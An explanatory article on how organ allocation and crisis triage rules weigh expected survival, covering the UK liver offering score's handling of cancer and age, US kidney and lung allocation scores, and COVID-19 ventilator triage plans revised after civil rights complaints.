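The best year after the change was much better than any year before it, and the worst was slightly worse. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly. These figures include the first wave of COVID-19, when centres could give a liver to any clinically urgent patient instead of the one the software named. They also include eight days in September 2019 when an untested software change altered the named offers.

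The supply of livers also fell. Surgeons carried out 819 transplants from donors after brain death in the year before the scheme and an average of about 660 a year afterwards, while new registrations stayed at almost 1,170 a year. A score can only reorder the queue, so deaths may rise in a given year just because fewer livers are available. We cannot tell from the review how many people would have died if the old system had distributed the same livers.

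### Why cancer could lower a patient's priority

An overall fall in deaths can hide a group that did badly. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues tested the original score on simulated patients with chronic liver disease, first without cancer and then with it. Cancer should shorten expected survival without a transplant, but the software predicted that patients would live about twice as long with a small tumour or several tumours, and about 1.5 times as long with a large one. The longer predicted survival without a transplant lowered their TBS and made an offer less likely.

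National figures for the first three years were consistent with this result. Cancer patients rarely received livers through the TBS, and they were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to die or be removed from the list because their condition worsened (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06).

Using separate models probably explains much of the anomaly. When a patient moves from the general model to the cancer model, the baseline curve and all the hazard ratios change, and the method does not require the cancer curve to be lower. The original cancer model of survival without a transplant was also based on just 660 registrations. Most of those patients had livers that still worked fairly well. Their median level of bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, was 21, compared with 57 for patients without cancer.

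Transplant clinicians in Leeds and London responded to the letter in July 2023, in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). One of them, Varuna Aluvihare, had served on the working group that revised the score. The letter's writers replied in the same issue. In the scheme's defence, the service had replaced the estimates in October 2022, five months before the letter appeared. Its own monitoring committee had drawn attention to the low number of offers to cancer patients, and the working group had been examining new estimates since before the letter.

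### What the 2022 update changed

The update expanded the data for survival without a transplant from 4,827 registrations to 8,393, and the data for survival after a transplant from 3,484 transplants to 6,261. The working group also tested 14 versions of the score by simulating one year of allocation, from April 2018, with 1,194 registrations and 559 donors. Cancer patients made up 21% of the simulated waiting list. NHS Blood and Transplant compares the versions in the companion results paper, also titled *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

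| Version | Deaths and removals | Livers for which a cancer patient came first | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score (Simulation 1) | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
| Original data, different baseline years (Simulation 8) | 52 | 24% | 3,659 |
| Recommended score (Simulation 14) | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

In reality, 61 patients died or left the list through deterioration that year, and cancer patients received 12% of the transplants. The simulated number of deaths and removals was 48 with the new estimates and 49 with the original score. Almost all of the difference between 61 and 48 therefore comes from the simulation itself, not the new estimates. The simulation used a single national list, and nearly every liver in it went to a recipient.

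The reference year for the baseline curves had a much larger effect on who came first. Changing it, with the same underlying data, raised the share of livers for which cancer patients came first from 5% to 24%, while deaths and removals barely changed. The working group rejected versions that put cancer patients first for less than 10% of livers or more often than their share of the list, because it judged that these would not give fair access. The score it recommended produced about 5% fewer patient-years than the original, so the group did not choose the version with the most patient-years.

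The group also stopped relying on the registry for the baseline curves of survival without a transplant, because the registry had so little data after two years. For chronic liver disease, the group took published death rates for a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related disease and applied them day by day for five years. For cancer, it used published survival among patients who had seemed suitable for a transplant but never received one. The committee found these curves more plausible, but they make the score depend partly on clinical judgement about which published figures to use.

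Older patients received more transplants in the simulations than in reality. People aged 60 or over received 213 of the actual transplants and 252 of those simulated under the recommended score. For people aged 17 to 49, the number fell from 156 to 131, although the list had similar numbers of patients in the two age groups. According to the NHS Blood and Transplant paper, this is because cancer patients, who tend to be older, were given higher priority.

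In the updated model for patients without cancer, a new estimate multiplied the risk of death without a transplant by 0.55 for patients in hospital. For the invented patient with a death rate of 0.5 a year, a hospital stay would have added about 320 days to expected survival without a transplant and taken the same amount off the TBS, if nothing else changed. Hospital patients are probably not safer than similar patients at home. More likely, many of the sickest received a liver before they could die on the list, and the statistical correction did not fully account for this. In May 2023 the service set the effect of inpatient status to zero, although the policy still lists it among the 16 characteristics.

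### Why older patients usually rank higher

Several of the researchers behind the *Lancet* letter published a study in 2024 testing the effect of age. They started with 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom Edinburgh's transplant unit had assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the UK waiting list. They combined the records with representative synthetic data and calculated what the TBS would predict for each patient.

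The older and younger patients were equally ill by the UK's standard severity score, UKELD, which uses blood tests and normally has to reach 49 before a patient can join the list. The median was 56 in both groups. Their predictions were very different:

| Median prediction | Ages 25 to 49 | Age 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
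| TBS | 706 | 1,317 |

(The medians do not subtract exactly, because the middle patient on one measure is not the middle patient on another.)

Almost the whole gap comes from survival without a transplant. The two groups score nearly the same for survival after a transplant, because no one can score more than 1,826 days. A 30-year-old recipient who lives another forty years gets credit for five of them. Even if the typical younger patient were certain to survive all five years with a new liver, the TBS would be only 1,826 − 861 = 965, still far below the older group's median.

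A 35-year-old who would live 2.4 years without a transplant and 30 years with one gains 27.6 years. A 65-year-old who would live 0.7 years without one and 12 years with one gains 11.3. If only the first five years are counted, the gains are 2.6 and 4.3 years, and the older patient comes first. A ten-year limit would still favour the older patient, by 9.3 years to 7.6, and the order changes only at a limit of about 13.7 years. In practice, a moderate extension would help younger patients more than it does in this example, because some older recipients die between the fifth and tenth years, but it might not reverse the ranking.

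PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, explains that the designers chose five years because they had no longer-term data. More data now exist on life after a transplant, and the groups want the service to consider giving more weight to later years. Survival without a transplant is harder to estimate. The waiting-list data run out after two years, or 730 days, so a prediction of 861 days has to depend on what happens after that. The younger patients' low scores therefore depend on the weakest part of the model.

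Some evidence suggests that older patients face more danger while they wait. In the service's figures for the year from April 2018, 7% of those aged 60 or over died or left the list because their condition worsened, compared with 3% of those aged 17 to 49. This supports the direction of the prediction but doesn't establish its size, because transplants affected who remained on the list and could die waiting. The Edinburgh study is similarly limited because it shows what the score predicts for patients assessed at one unit, but did not observe how long they would have lived without a transplant.

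In the model, some older patients reached a score that would probably bring an offer before they were ill enough to join the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to reach that score. The American and Eurotransplant scores did not favour either age group when the researchers applied them to the same patients.

Most patients knew nothing about this until November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had found out about the score by accident. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, a commentary on that investigation, accepts that the algorithm saved more lives than the previous system but criticises details of its design. One is the five-year limit, which could be changed without returning to the old system. Whether a fair system should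 favour younger patients at all is a separate question.

### Quality of life and the planned redesign

The patient groups also asked for quality of life to count. One person who had waited more than three years told the groups, "I wasn't living; I was existing." Another, who had a transplant at 27, had planned suicide while on the list. The TBS gives low priority to patients in this condition if they can survive for years without a transplant.

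Quality weights would change the calculation. The table below shows how for two patients with the median survival times from the Edinburgh study, using invented weights of 0.4 for life on the waiting list and 0.8 for life after a transplant.

| | Younger patient | Older patient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days gained | 1,573 − 861 = 712 | 1,599 − 263 = 1,336 | 624 |
| Quality-adjusted days gained | (1,573 × 0.8) − (861 × 0.4) = 914 | (1,599 × 0.8) − (263 × 0.4) = 1,174 | 260 |

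The older patient still comes first, but the gap shrinks by more than half. The younger patient now gets credit for 861 days of better health. The patient groups acknowledge that quality of life is difficult to measure comparably across liver diseases.

NHS Blood and Transplant has since reviewed the scheme. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, says the aim is to decide whether to keep or change it. According to *NLOS*, a response from the charity PSC Support, the review committee's draft report of September 2025 recommended substantial changes. PSC Support is for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. The committee wanted a simpler score based on need, with measures of quality of life and extra points for certain diagnoses. It said that age should not enter the score as an unadjusted variable.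 Patients would be able to appeal against their priority and use a public tool to calculate their own score. At present, a National Appeals Panel considers patients who fall outside the usual criteria for joining the list.

A score based on need would drop the subtraction on which the TBS is based. This would remove the five-year cap on the life counted after a transplant, but the score would no longer reward a good match between patient and liver unless the designers found another way to include it. PSC Support backs the change only if the new score includes more than the risk of death. It wants centres to keep choosing who receives livers from donors after circulatory death until the new system has proved fair, because doctors have used those livers to help patients left waiting under the TBS.

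The review was complete by the end of 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work of implementing it. Rowe co-wrote the *Lancet* letter on cancer patients. The new system may take some time. The draft report noted that scheme changes agreed more than five years earlier were still not in the software.

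## How do US lung and kidney rules weigh expected survival?

US kidney and lung rules also use survival forecasts, but unlike the UK liver score, they don't rank patients by life-years gained. The kidney rules use expected survival after a transplant to give some adults priority for the best kidneys, and otherwise rely mainly on waiting time. The lung rules turn two survival forecasts into points and add points for factors such as blood group and proximity to the donor. Neither set of rules adjusts survival for quality of life, although a kidney score proposed in 2008 did.

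The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for both organs. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it.

### A kidney score that counted dialysis years at 0.8

In the 2000s, kidneys went mostly to whoever had waited longest. OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008) proposed ranking adults partly by Life Years from Transplant (LYFT), the extra life a patient could expect from a particular kidney. Dialysis can keep people alive for years after their kidneys fail, so the score compared life with a transplant to life on dialysis. OPTN's kidney committee multiplied each year on dialysis by 0.8, because published studies had found that quality of life was lower on dialysis than with a working transplant:

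LYFT = years with a working transplant + 0.8 × years on dialysis after it fails − 0.8 × years on dialysis without a transplant

This is a QALY calculation with only two quality weights, 1 for life with a working transplant and 0.8 for life on dialysis. OPTN's example is a 55-year-old with diabetes who would live 4.0 years on dialysis or 7.6 years with a transplant, a difference of 3.6 years before weighting. If the transplant worked for all 7.6 years, the weighted score would be 7.6 − (0.8 × 4.0) = 4.4.

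The weight could also change the order of patients. Suppose a healthier patient would live 12 years on dialysis or 15.6 with a transplant. The unweighted gain is again 3.6 years, but the weighted score is 15.6 − (0.8 × 12) = 6.0. This patient moves ahead because the transplant replaces 12 years of dialysis instead of four.

The committee based each forecast on median survival, the time by which half of similar patients would have died. It had also tried fixed time horizons of 10 to 30 years, but rejected them because kidney recipients live for a relatively long time. Shorter horizons favoured patients likely to die soon without a transplant, and longer ones favoured those likely to live longer after one.

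LYFT was only one part of the proposed allocation score:

Score = LYFT × 0.8 × (1 − D) + years on dialysis × (0.8 × D + 0.2) + 0.04 × S

D is an index of the donor kidney's quality, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. S is the percentage of donors whose tissue the patient's antibodies would attack, so a higher S means a suitable kidney is harder to find. The table shows two invented patients with no such antibodies.

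| Patient | LYFT | Years on dialysis | Score for a good kidney (D = 0.1) | Score for a poor kidney (D = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 10 | 1 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| L | 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 5.7 |

K comes first for the good kidney and L for the poor one. The order changes when D is about 0.43.

Even for the best kidneys, LYFT received at most 80% of the weight, and time on dialysis received the rest. The committee capped LYFT's weight because patients who expected to get a kidney from the list right away might stop looking for a living donor. The committee predicted that the new system would add more than 3,000 life-years in its first year.

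### The rule that replaced LYFT

Transplant programmes objected that a patient's priority could change greatly from one donor to the next, so they would not know whose medical tests to keep up to date. The committee tried sorting patients and kidneys into five matching bands, but waiting times then differed substantially between bands. It also drafted a rule matching donors and recipients by age, but abandoned it over concerns about age discrimination.

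After more than 50 simulation runs, OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) proposed a simpler rule that would give the fifth of adult candidates with the longest estimated post-transplant survival (EPTS) priority for the fifth of kidneys likely to last longest. OPTN approved the policy in June 2013, and it took effect in 2014.

The Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) ranks donated kidneys by percentile, with lower numbers for better kidneys. The original version used ten facts about the donor, including age, diabetes, high blood pressure and cause of death.

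EPTS uses four facts about the candidate: age, years on dialysis, diabetes, and whether they have already had an organ transplant. LYFT had used 17 facts about the candidate, the donor and the match between them. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025) gives the formula. For a candidate over 25 without diabetes, it comes down to:

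Raw EPTS = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 0.398 if they have had a transplant + 0.130 if they are not yet on dialysis

The software converts the raw score to a percentile of the waiting list, and a candidate at 20% or below gets the priority. One of the guide's examples is a 52-year-old with no diabetes, dialysis or earlier transplant. The raw score is (0.047 × 27.9) + 0.130 = 1.44, which corresponds to 18%, so the candidate qualifies. A 22-year-old with diabetes, two earlier transplants and almost seven years on dialysis has a raw score of 1.87, which corresponds to 32%, so this candidate does not qualify. If the 52-year-old had diabetes, the raw score would be 1.94, also too high to qualify.

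EPTS predicts only how long someone would live after a transplant. It does not subtract the years they would live on dialysis, so it cannot show who would gain most.

EPTS is also imprecise. It correctly predicts which of two recipients will live longer about 69% of the time, compared with about 72% for a model using all the available data. OPTN therefore uses EPTS only to divide candidates into two groups, and orders each group by waiting time, antibodies and tissue matching. EPTS doesn't affect who gets the other 80% of kidneys. If a hospital omits or doesn't verify one of the four facts, the software treats the candidate as outside the top fifth.

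### How many life-years did the kidney rule add?

OPTN predicted in 2012 that its proposal would add 8,380 life-years annually from the same supply of kidneys. In a later account of the simulations, *New National Allocation Policy for Deceased Donor Kidneys in the United States* (2014), Israni, Salkowski and colleagues put the gain at 9,130. In their model, median survival after a transplant rose from 11.82 years to 12.65, and they multiplied the 0.83-year difference by 11,000 transplants.

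Part of that increase comes from choosing people who would have lived longer anyway. In the simulation, the share of transplants going to people aged 18 to 34 rose from 10.4% to 15.4%, while the share going to people aged 65 or over fell from 18.4% to 15.7%. Israni and colleagues also estimated how much longer recipients would live than if they had stayed on the waiting list, and the median gain rose only from 5.01 to 5.24 years. Across 11,000 transplants, that 0.23-year difference adds up to about 2,500 life-years, little more than a quarter of the headline figure. OPTN's proposal drew on most of the same data, so the same caution probably applies to its figure of 8,380.

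The policy also gave more priority to patients with many antibodies, who face a higher risk of rejection. *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system* suggests that middle-aged recipients may have accounted for a disproportionate share of excess deaths after the 2014 change, a result the simulations did not predict.

Researchers still use LYFT to measure the benefit of a transplant, although it never became part of the ranking. In *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years*, Stedman, Ahearn and colleagues (2025) estimated an overall LYFT of five years for candidates over 55. The figure fell by less than one year between 1995 and 2020, partly because policy changes widened access to transplants. Older candidates therefore have a lot to gain from a transplant, even though few qualify for priority for the best kidneys.

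### Lungs: from one year after transplant to five

Before March 2023, OPTN ranked lung patients by the Lung Allocation Score, which compared two forecasts of one year each:

Raw score = days expected in the first year after a transplant − 2 × days expected in the next year without one

The software then rescaled the result to run from 0 to 100. A patient expected to live 100 days without a transplant and 300 with one had a raw score of 300 − (2 × 100) = 100. A patient expected to live 300 days without one and 350 with one scored 350 − (2 × 300) = −250, and so ranked lower. Because survival on the waiting list had double weight, the score mostly favoured patients in immediate danger. It excluded survival beyond the first year after transplant, so a recipient likely to live 15 months counted the same as one likely to live 15 years.

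Under OPTN policy, if a test result was missing or out of date, the software substituted either a normal value or the one that produced the lowest score. Distance could also override the score, because patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor came first. For example, a patient 248 miles away would get an offer before a sicker one at 252 (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022, *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system on US lung transplantation*).

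The Composite Allocation Score replaced this system in March 2023 and made distance one part of a single total. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the original weights and the revised ones, which took effect in May 2026:

| Part of the score | Maximum points from March 2023 | Maximum points from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival on the waiting list, over one year | 25 | 23.6 |
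| Expected survival after a transplant, over five years | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood group, antibodies and height | 15 | 14.2 |
| Age under 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Previous organ donation while alive | 5 | 4.7 |
| Placement efficiency (closeness to the donor) | 10 | 15 |

A lung candidate gets more points for shorter expected survival on the waiting list and for longer expected survival after a transplant. Breathlessness counts only if it changes the candidate's predicted survival.

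Take an invented adult, M, with blood group O. M can expect to live 146 days of the next year without a transplant and 1,278 days of the five years after one. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that points rise in a straight line with survival, although the official scales may be curved. Under the 2023 weights, M's points are:

- Waiting-list survival: 25 × (1 − 146 ÷ 365) = 15
- Survival after a transplant: 25 × (1,278 ÷ 1,826) = 17.5
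- Blood group O: 5
- Placement efficiency, for a distant donor: 2

The total is 39.5. M might lose an offer to a patient who is sicker (the first part of the calculation) or closer (the last part).

The two survival forecasts have equal weight but cover different lengths of time. In this simplified version, one day less of expected survival on the waiting list adds as many points as five more days of expected survival after a transplant. Under the old score, it equaled two more days. However, patients can now earn points for expected survival in the second to fifth years after a transplant, which the old score did not count.

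The lung score's time horizons also help younger patients more than the UK liver score's do, because the lung score counts at most one year of survival without a transplant, while the liver score counts up to five. A patient who would live four years without a transplant therefore loses no more points than one who would live exactly one year.

### What the simulations predicted for lungs

Before the change, Valapour and colleagues simulated six versions of the new score ten times each, using patients who were on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019. The table gives each version's average number of deaths on the waiting list over the two years, compared with 435 under the old rules.

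| Weight of waiting-list survival relative to survival after a transplant | 10% for placement | 15% for placement | 20% for placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 260 | 269 | 280 |
| Double | 231 | 236 | 247 |

OPTN adopted the version with equal weights and 10% for placement, which had 40% fewer deaths than the old rules in simulation. Keeping the double weight would have prevented another 29 deaths, but equal weights sent more lungs to the patients with the best chances after a transplant. Two-year post-transplant survival was similar in every version. The researchers could not follow recipients for longer, so they did not test the five-year outcome that counts toward the score.

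Transplant rates rose considerably for children and moderately for adults aged 18 to 49. The share of recipients aged 65 or over fell from 36% under the old rules to 30–33%, depending on the version. Deaths on the waiting list still fell in every age group.

The simulation predicted that patients with blood group O would benefit most, with their transplant rate rising from 1.54 per patient-year to between 1.84 and 1.93. But the rate fell after March 2023, according to a public comment by Neeraj Sinha, who works for an OPTN member institution and was commenting in a personal capacity. Sinha says that the new system had removed the priority for patients with the same blood group as the donor, and that the simulation had underestimated the effect. OPTN gave group O patients more points in September 2023, and Sinha says their transplant rate then improved.

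An anonymous transplant physician wrote in another comment that the new score had led to short waits and to fewer deaths on the waiting list than the old score, but gave no figures. The error over blood group O is a reason not to treat the simulated 40% fall as the actual result.

### The dispute over distance

Lungs sometimes go to patients outside the ranked order, which weakens the ranking's effect. OPTN calls this allocation out of sequence. In October 2025, HRSA reported that preliminary analyses had found a rise in this practice that correlated with the 2023 change to lung allocation. On 20 November 2025, the OPTN board responded by raising the weight of placement efficiency from 10% to 15%. The board expected people to follow the list more often if journeys were shorter and logistics simpler, but OPTN accepts that the change will not completely solve the problem.

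The correlation does not show that the score caused the rise. The anonymous physician argues that such departures increase after any new policy while staff learn it, and says they had already been declining and have since returned to their earlier level. If that is right, enforcing the existing rules might have been enough.

The extra five points can change which candidate ranks first. N, another hypothetical adult, has blood group A, lives near the donor, and can expect 219 days without a transplant and 1,461 after one. The next table assumes that M and N each get the same proportion of the placement points after the revision as before, and that N gets no points for blood group.

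| Part of the score | M, 2023 weights | N, 2023 weights | M, 2026 weights | N, 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 15 | 10 | 14.2 | 9.4 |
| Survival after a transplant | 17.5 | 20 | 16.5 | 18.9 |
| Blood group | 5 | 0 | 4.7 | 0 |
| Placement efficiency | 2 | 9 | 3 | 13.5 |
| Total | 39.5 | 39 | 38.4 | 41.8 |

M, who is sicker, ranked first under the old weights and now ranks second. On the same straight-line scale, being as close as possible to the donor rather than as far as possible now offsets a difference of 232 days in expected waiting-list survival, up from 146.

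The revision also affects exceptions, which a lung review board grants when the usual calculation does not suit a patient. An exception worth 80% of the waiting-list points used to add 20 points and now adds 18.9, without a new review by the board.

Valapour and colleagues' results suggest that the revision might increase deaths slightly. Raising the placement weight from 10% to 15% increased simulated deaths from 260 to 269, and the weight affected women more than men. But the simulated policy differed from the one the board adopted. The simulation took all five percentage points from the two survival forecasts, whereas OPTN also took some from blood group, antibodies, height, childhood and past donation.

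Of the five points, about 1.4 each came from waiting-list survival, survival after a transplant, and the combined category for children and past donors. Blood group, antibodies and height together lost about 0.8. Several public comments incorrectly say that all five points came from medical urgency or from categories describing the patient's medical condition.

Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital, object on behalf of older patients with scarred lungs. In their comment, they say these patients already lose points for shorter expected survival after a transplant and may need lungs from further away. They also point out that hospitals unwilling to travel can already filter out distant offers. But the effect on older patients is uncertain, because the revision also gives less weight to survival after a transplant, the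 part of the score on which they tend to do worst.

Sinha would prefer to reverse the change. If OPTN keeps the extra points for placement, Sinha suggests taking them all from the 20 points for children. With 15 points, children would still rank well ahead of adults. Sinha also objects that the score keeps adding points as urgency rises, even when a patient is too ill to benefit much from a transplant. The points for survival after a transplant are meant to balance this, but they cannot do so fully if a patient gains more points for urgency than they lose for survival.

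Much of the opposition concerns how the board made the decision. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient charity, asked HRSA and OPTN in a February letter to clarify the change. It says that OPTN's lung committee unanimously opposed the revision, fearing more deaths among the sickest patients, and that the board used an emergency procedure to act before the usual public consultation. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also criticised the lack of evidence and warned that patients with blood group O or many antibodies could find it harder to get lungs.

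The Lung Transplant Foundation reports that the new weights took effect in May 2026 while OPTN put the proposal through its formal policy process, and that public comments closed on 3 July. Sinha notes that the emergency change expires after twelve months and wants OPTN to use the consultation to restore the earlier weights.

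## Do triage rules and triage models count years of life?

Some do, but only roughly. In 2020, several US states planned to ration ventilators using scores that combined a patient's chance of leaving hospital alive with a broad judgement of how long they would live afterwards. The scores did not use QALYs, DALYs or the value of a statistical life, and they did not predict survival in days or years as the organ scores do. After disability groups complained, federal officials persuaded several states to stop considering long-term survival.

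Hospitals use plans called crisis standards of care to choose between patients, a process called triage, when a disaster leaves too few beds or machines. Triage teams have to work quickly and often without full records. In Massachusetts, the target for a first assessment was 90 minutes.

### How one state plan scored patients

The first part of the score usually came from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a standard measure of how ill an intensive care patient is. It gives 0 to 4 points for each of six systems: lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. A higher total means worse organ failure and a greater risk of dying in hospital.

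The second part was for illnesses likely to shorten the patient's life even after recovery. White (2020), in *Model hospital policy for allocation of ventilators*, combined the two parts into a score from 1 to 8, with lower scores going first. A plan that the Massachusetts Department of Public Health (2020) issued on 7 April used the same range, and its stated aims were to save the most lives and the most life-years. It gave adults these points:

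| Part of the score | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA total | Below 6 | 6 to 9 | 10 to 12 | Above 12 |
| Other illness | – | Major condition that substantially reduces long-term survival | – | Severe condition, with death likely within a year |

Patients with a total score of 1 to 3 had the highest priority, those with 4 or 5 came next, and those with 6 to 8 came last. Hospital leaders and the triage team would decide at least twice a day which groups could have intensive care. If there weren't enough beds for everyone in a group, the patients in it with lower scores went first.

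In October, the Massachusetts Department of Public Health (2020) issued a revision that had no two-point category for other illnesses. It also narrowed the top group to scores of 1 and 2 and widened the middle group to 3 to 5. The table applies both versions to two invented patients.

| | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 45 | 70 |
| SOFA total | 8 | 11 |
| Other illness | Heart failure that substantially reduces long-term survival, but is unlikely to cause death within a year | None |
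| April score | 2 + 2 = 4 (middle group) | 3 + 0 = 3 (top group) |
| October score | 2 + 0 = 2 (top group) | 3 + 0 = 3 (middle group) |

G gets the ventilator under the April plan, although F has less organ failure and is more likely to leave hospital alive. Under the October plan, F gets it.

Suppose F has a 0.7 chance of survival and would then live 8 years, while G has a 0.5 chance and would live 14. F's expected life-years are 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 and G's are 0.5 × 14 = 7, so the April order, which puts G first, saves more life-years, while the October order, which puts F first, saves more lives. If F would instead live 12 years, F's expected life-years would be 8.4, and F should come first by either measure. The April score would still put G first, because it gives two points to every major condition, whether the patient has 8 years left or 12.

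### What the points left out

The April score did not include age. A 30-year-old and an 85-year-old with the same SOFA total and no other serious illness got the same score, although the younger patient might have fifty more years to live. Age mattered only in a tie, when patients were grouped into five age bands and younger bands went first. If patients were still tied, the hospital would draw lots. The department justified the age bands by arguing that everyone should have an equal opportunity to live through each stage of life, an idea close to the fair innings argument.

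Two adjustments did not depend on the patient's own survival. The plan took two points off a patient's score for a pregnancy that had reached viability, enough to offset the points for a major illness. It also gave extra priority to people whose work was vital to the pandemic response, without specifying how much.

The plan told triage officers to ignore disability and perceived quality of life, so officially it did not weight life-years by quality. In *Structural Ableism*, Snyder (2022) describes serving on a hospital's triage committee as a physician with paraplegia. When Snyder asked whether the plan's life-years were quality-adjusted, no clinical leader could answer directly. Kidney and heart specialists were also uneasy about estimating survival for patients with several illnesses.

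Snyder feared that clinicians would give disabled patients lower priority without meaning to. This is one doctor's account of one hospital, but the plan's design creates the risk. The two-point category depended on whether a condition had a "substantial" effect on long-term survival, and a clinician who thought badly of life with a disability could let that view influence the judgment.

The October revision made the four points harder to assign by requiring at least two physicians to agree, with a high degree of confidence, that the patient was likely to die within a year. A diagnosis of dementia, heart failure or end-stage kidney disease was not enough.

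The one-year limit created a sharp cut-off. A patient with a SOFA total of 5 who would probably die in 11 months scored 5, with 1 point for SOFA and 4 for life expectancy. A patient with a SOFA total of 14 and no life-limiting illness scored 4 and went first, despite being much less likely to leave hospital alive. If the first patient had been expected to live 13 months, the score would have been 1.

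### What the civil rights office asked states to change

The Office for Civil Rights (OCR) at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the laws against disability and age discrimination in federally funded health care. In March 2020, it warned hospitals that these laws still applied in an emergency. It first worked with states on triage plans that singled out particular disabilities, and only later on removing long-term survival as a criterion.

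Alabama was the first state to resolve a federal civil rights case over its ventilator triage rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020), a 2010 state document allegedly allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" or moderate to severe dementia, and appeared to allow age cut-offs. Alabama had published new guidelines in February 2020, but the old document was still on some state websites. The state agreed to remove it and not to use similar provisions again.

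Pennsylvania's original plan used a score much like Massachusetts's. The advocacy group Disability Rights Pennsylvania (2020) objected in its complaint that the plan gave patients two or four extra points for having listed diagnoses. HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020) reports that the state removed criteria that automatically lowered the priority of people with particular disabilities, and required individual assessments instead. The new plan still counted long-term survival. FOX43, a local television station, reported that its points depended on a patient's prospects over the next year and the next five years, with the aim of saving both lives and life-years.

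Tennessee went further in June. In HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020), the changes include removing long-term life expectancy and telling providers to consider only the risk of imminent death. Later revisions followed the same approach:

| Place | Date of announcement | Long-term life expectancy | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | April 2020 | Not among the announced changes | No exclusions for particular disabilities or strict age cut-offs |
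| Pennsylvania | April 2020 | Still counted | Individual assessment instead of automatic penalties for listed disabilities |
| Tennessee | June 2020 | Removed | Adjustments to the survival score for disabled patients; hospitals should not reassign a patient's own ventilator |
| Utah | August 2020 | Removed | As in Tennessee, plus a ban on pressing patients to refuse treatment and on blanket do-not-resuscitate policies |
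| North Carolina, North Texas, Southwest Texas and the Indian Health Service | January 2021 | Prohibited | Much the same as Utah |
| Arizona | May 2021 | Prohibited | Adjustments to the survival score and to communication with disabled patients |

The Utah entry comes from HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020). The American Hospital Association (2021) lists the four bodies that made changes in January 2021, and the Bazelon Center (2021), a disability rights organisation, describes Arizona's revision.

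OCR closed the Alabama, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Utah cases without finding any of the states liable. The states had agreed to change their plans, so the cases did not settle whether counting life-years was illegal. OCR took a clearer position in guidance that HHS published in February 2022, which told providers not to consider whether a disabled patient might die sooner than others after treatment. Providers could still give lower priority to someone likely to die in the short term even with aggressive treatment, such as a patient with multiple organ failure who was not expected to leave hospital alive.

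OCR gave two main reasons. The first was that long-term forecasts are uncertain and tend to screen out disabled people. The second was that a patient's survival years later has little to do with whether a ventilator helps them during a temporary shortage. Snyder's account supports the first reason, since even specialists doubted their own forecasts. The second is more open to dispute, because a patient who dies for lack of a ventilator loses all the years they would otherwise have lived, even if the shortage is temporary.

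Culotta (2022), in *Understanding the Distributive Equity Framework for Allocating Scarce Medical Resources*, argues that anti-discrimination law sets only a minimum standard and cannot decide between patients with equally legitimate claims. Culotta favours a principle developed by the law professor Talha Syed, which gives patients higher priority the worse off they are and the more they could benefit. Under this principle, states could consider life expectancy after treatment, along with age, severity of illness and the chance of survival. To turn this into a score, someone would still have to decide how much extra benefit outweighs a given amount of need.

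Massachusetts is not on HHS's published list of state resolutions, and its October plan still used a longer time horizon than OCR recommended. OCR's best practices allow hospitals to consider death before discharge or "imminently after" it, whereas Massachusetts considered death at any time in the following year.

Federal rules also generally bar hospitals from naming age as a reason for lower priority, even as one factor among many. The main exception is when age stands in for something that the hospital has to measure, can reasonably estimate from age, and cannot practically measure directly. The hospital has to prove that it meets these conditions. The five age bands in the April plan would probably have failed this test, because the department used them to give people an equal chance at each stage of life rather than to estimate survival. In October, it replaced them with a single preference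 for patients under 18, which applied only if doctors could not separate tied patients by their chance of surviving the current illness.

### Correcting the organ-failure score for disability

The score can still be inaccurate after long-term survival is removed from it. SOFA measures brain function with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which tests whether patients open their eyes, speak intelligibly and move when asked. A person with cerebral palsy may score badly on speech or movement because of a lifelong disability rather than the illness that brought them to hospital.

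Suppose such a patient is fully alert but can make only sounds that the doctor does not understand. This lowers the patient's coma scale score from 15 to 12, which adds two points to SOFA. If the other organs account for 8 points, the SOFA total rises from 8 to 10. Under the October plan in Massachusetts, the patient's triage score would then rise from 2 to 3, moving them from the top group to the middle one.

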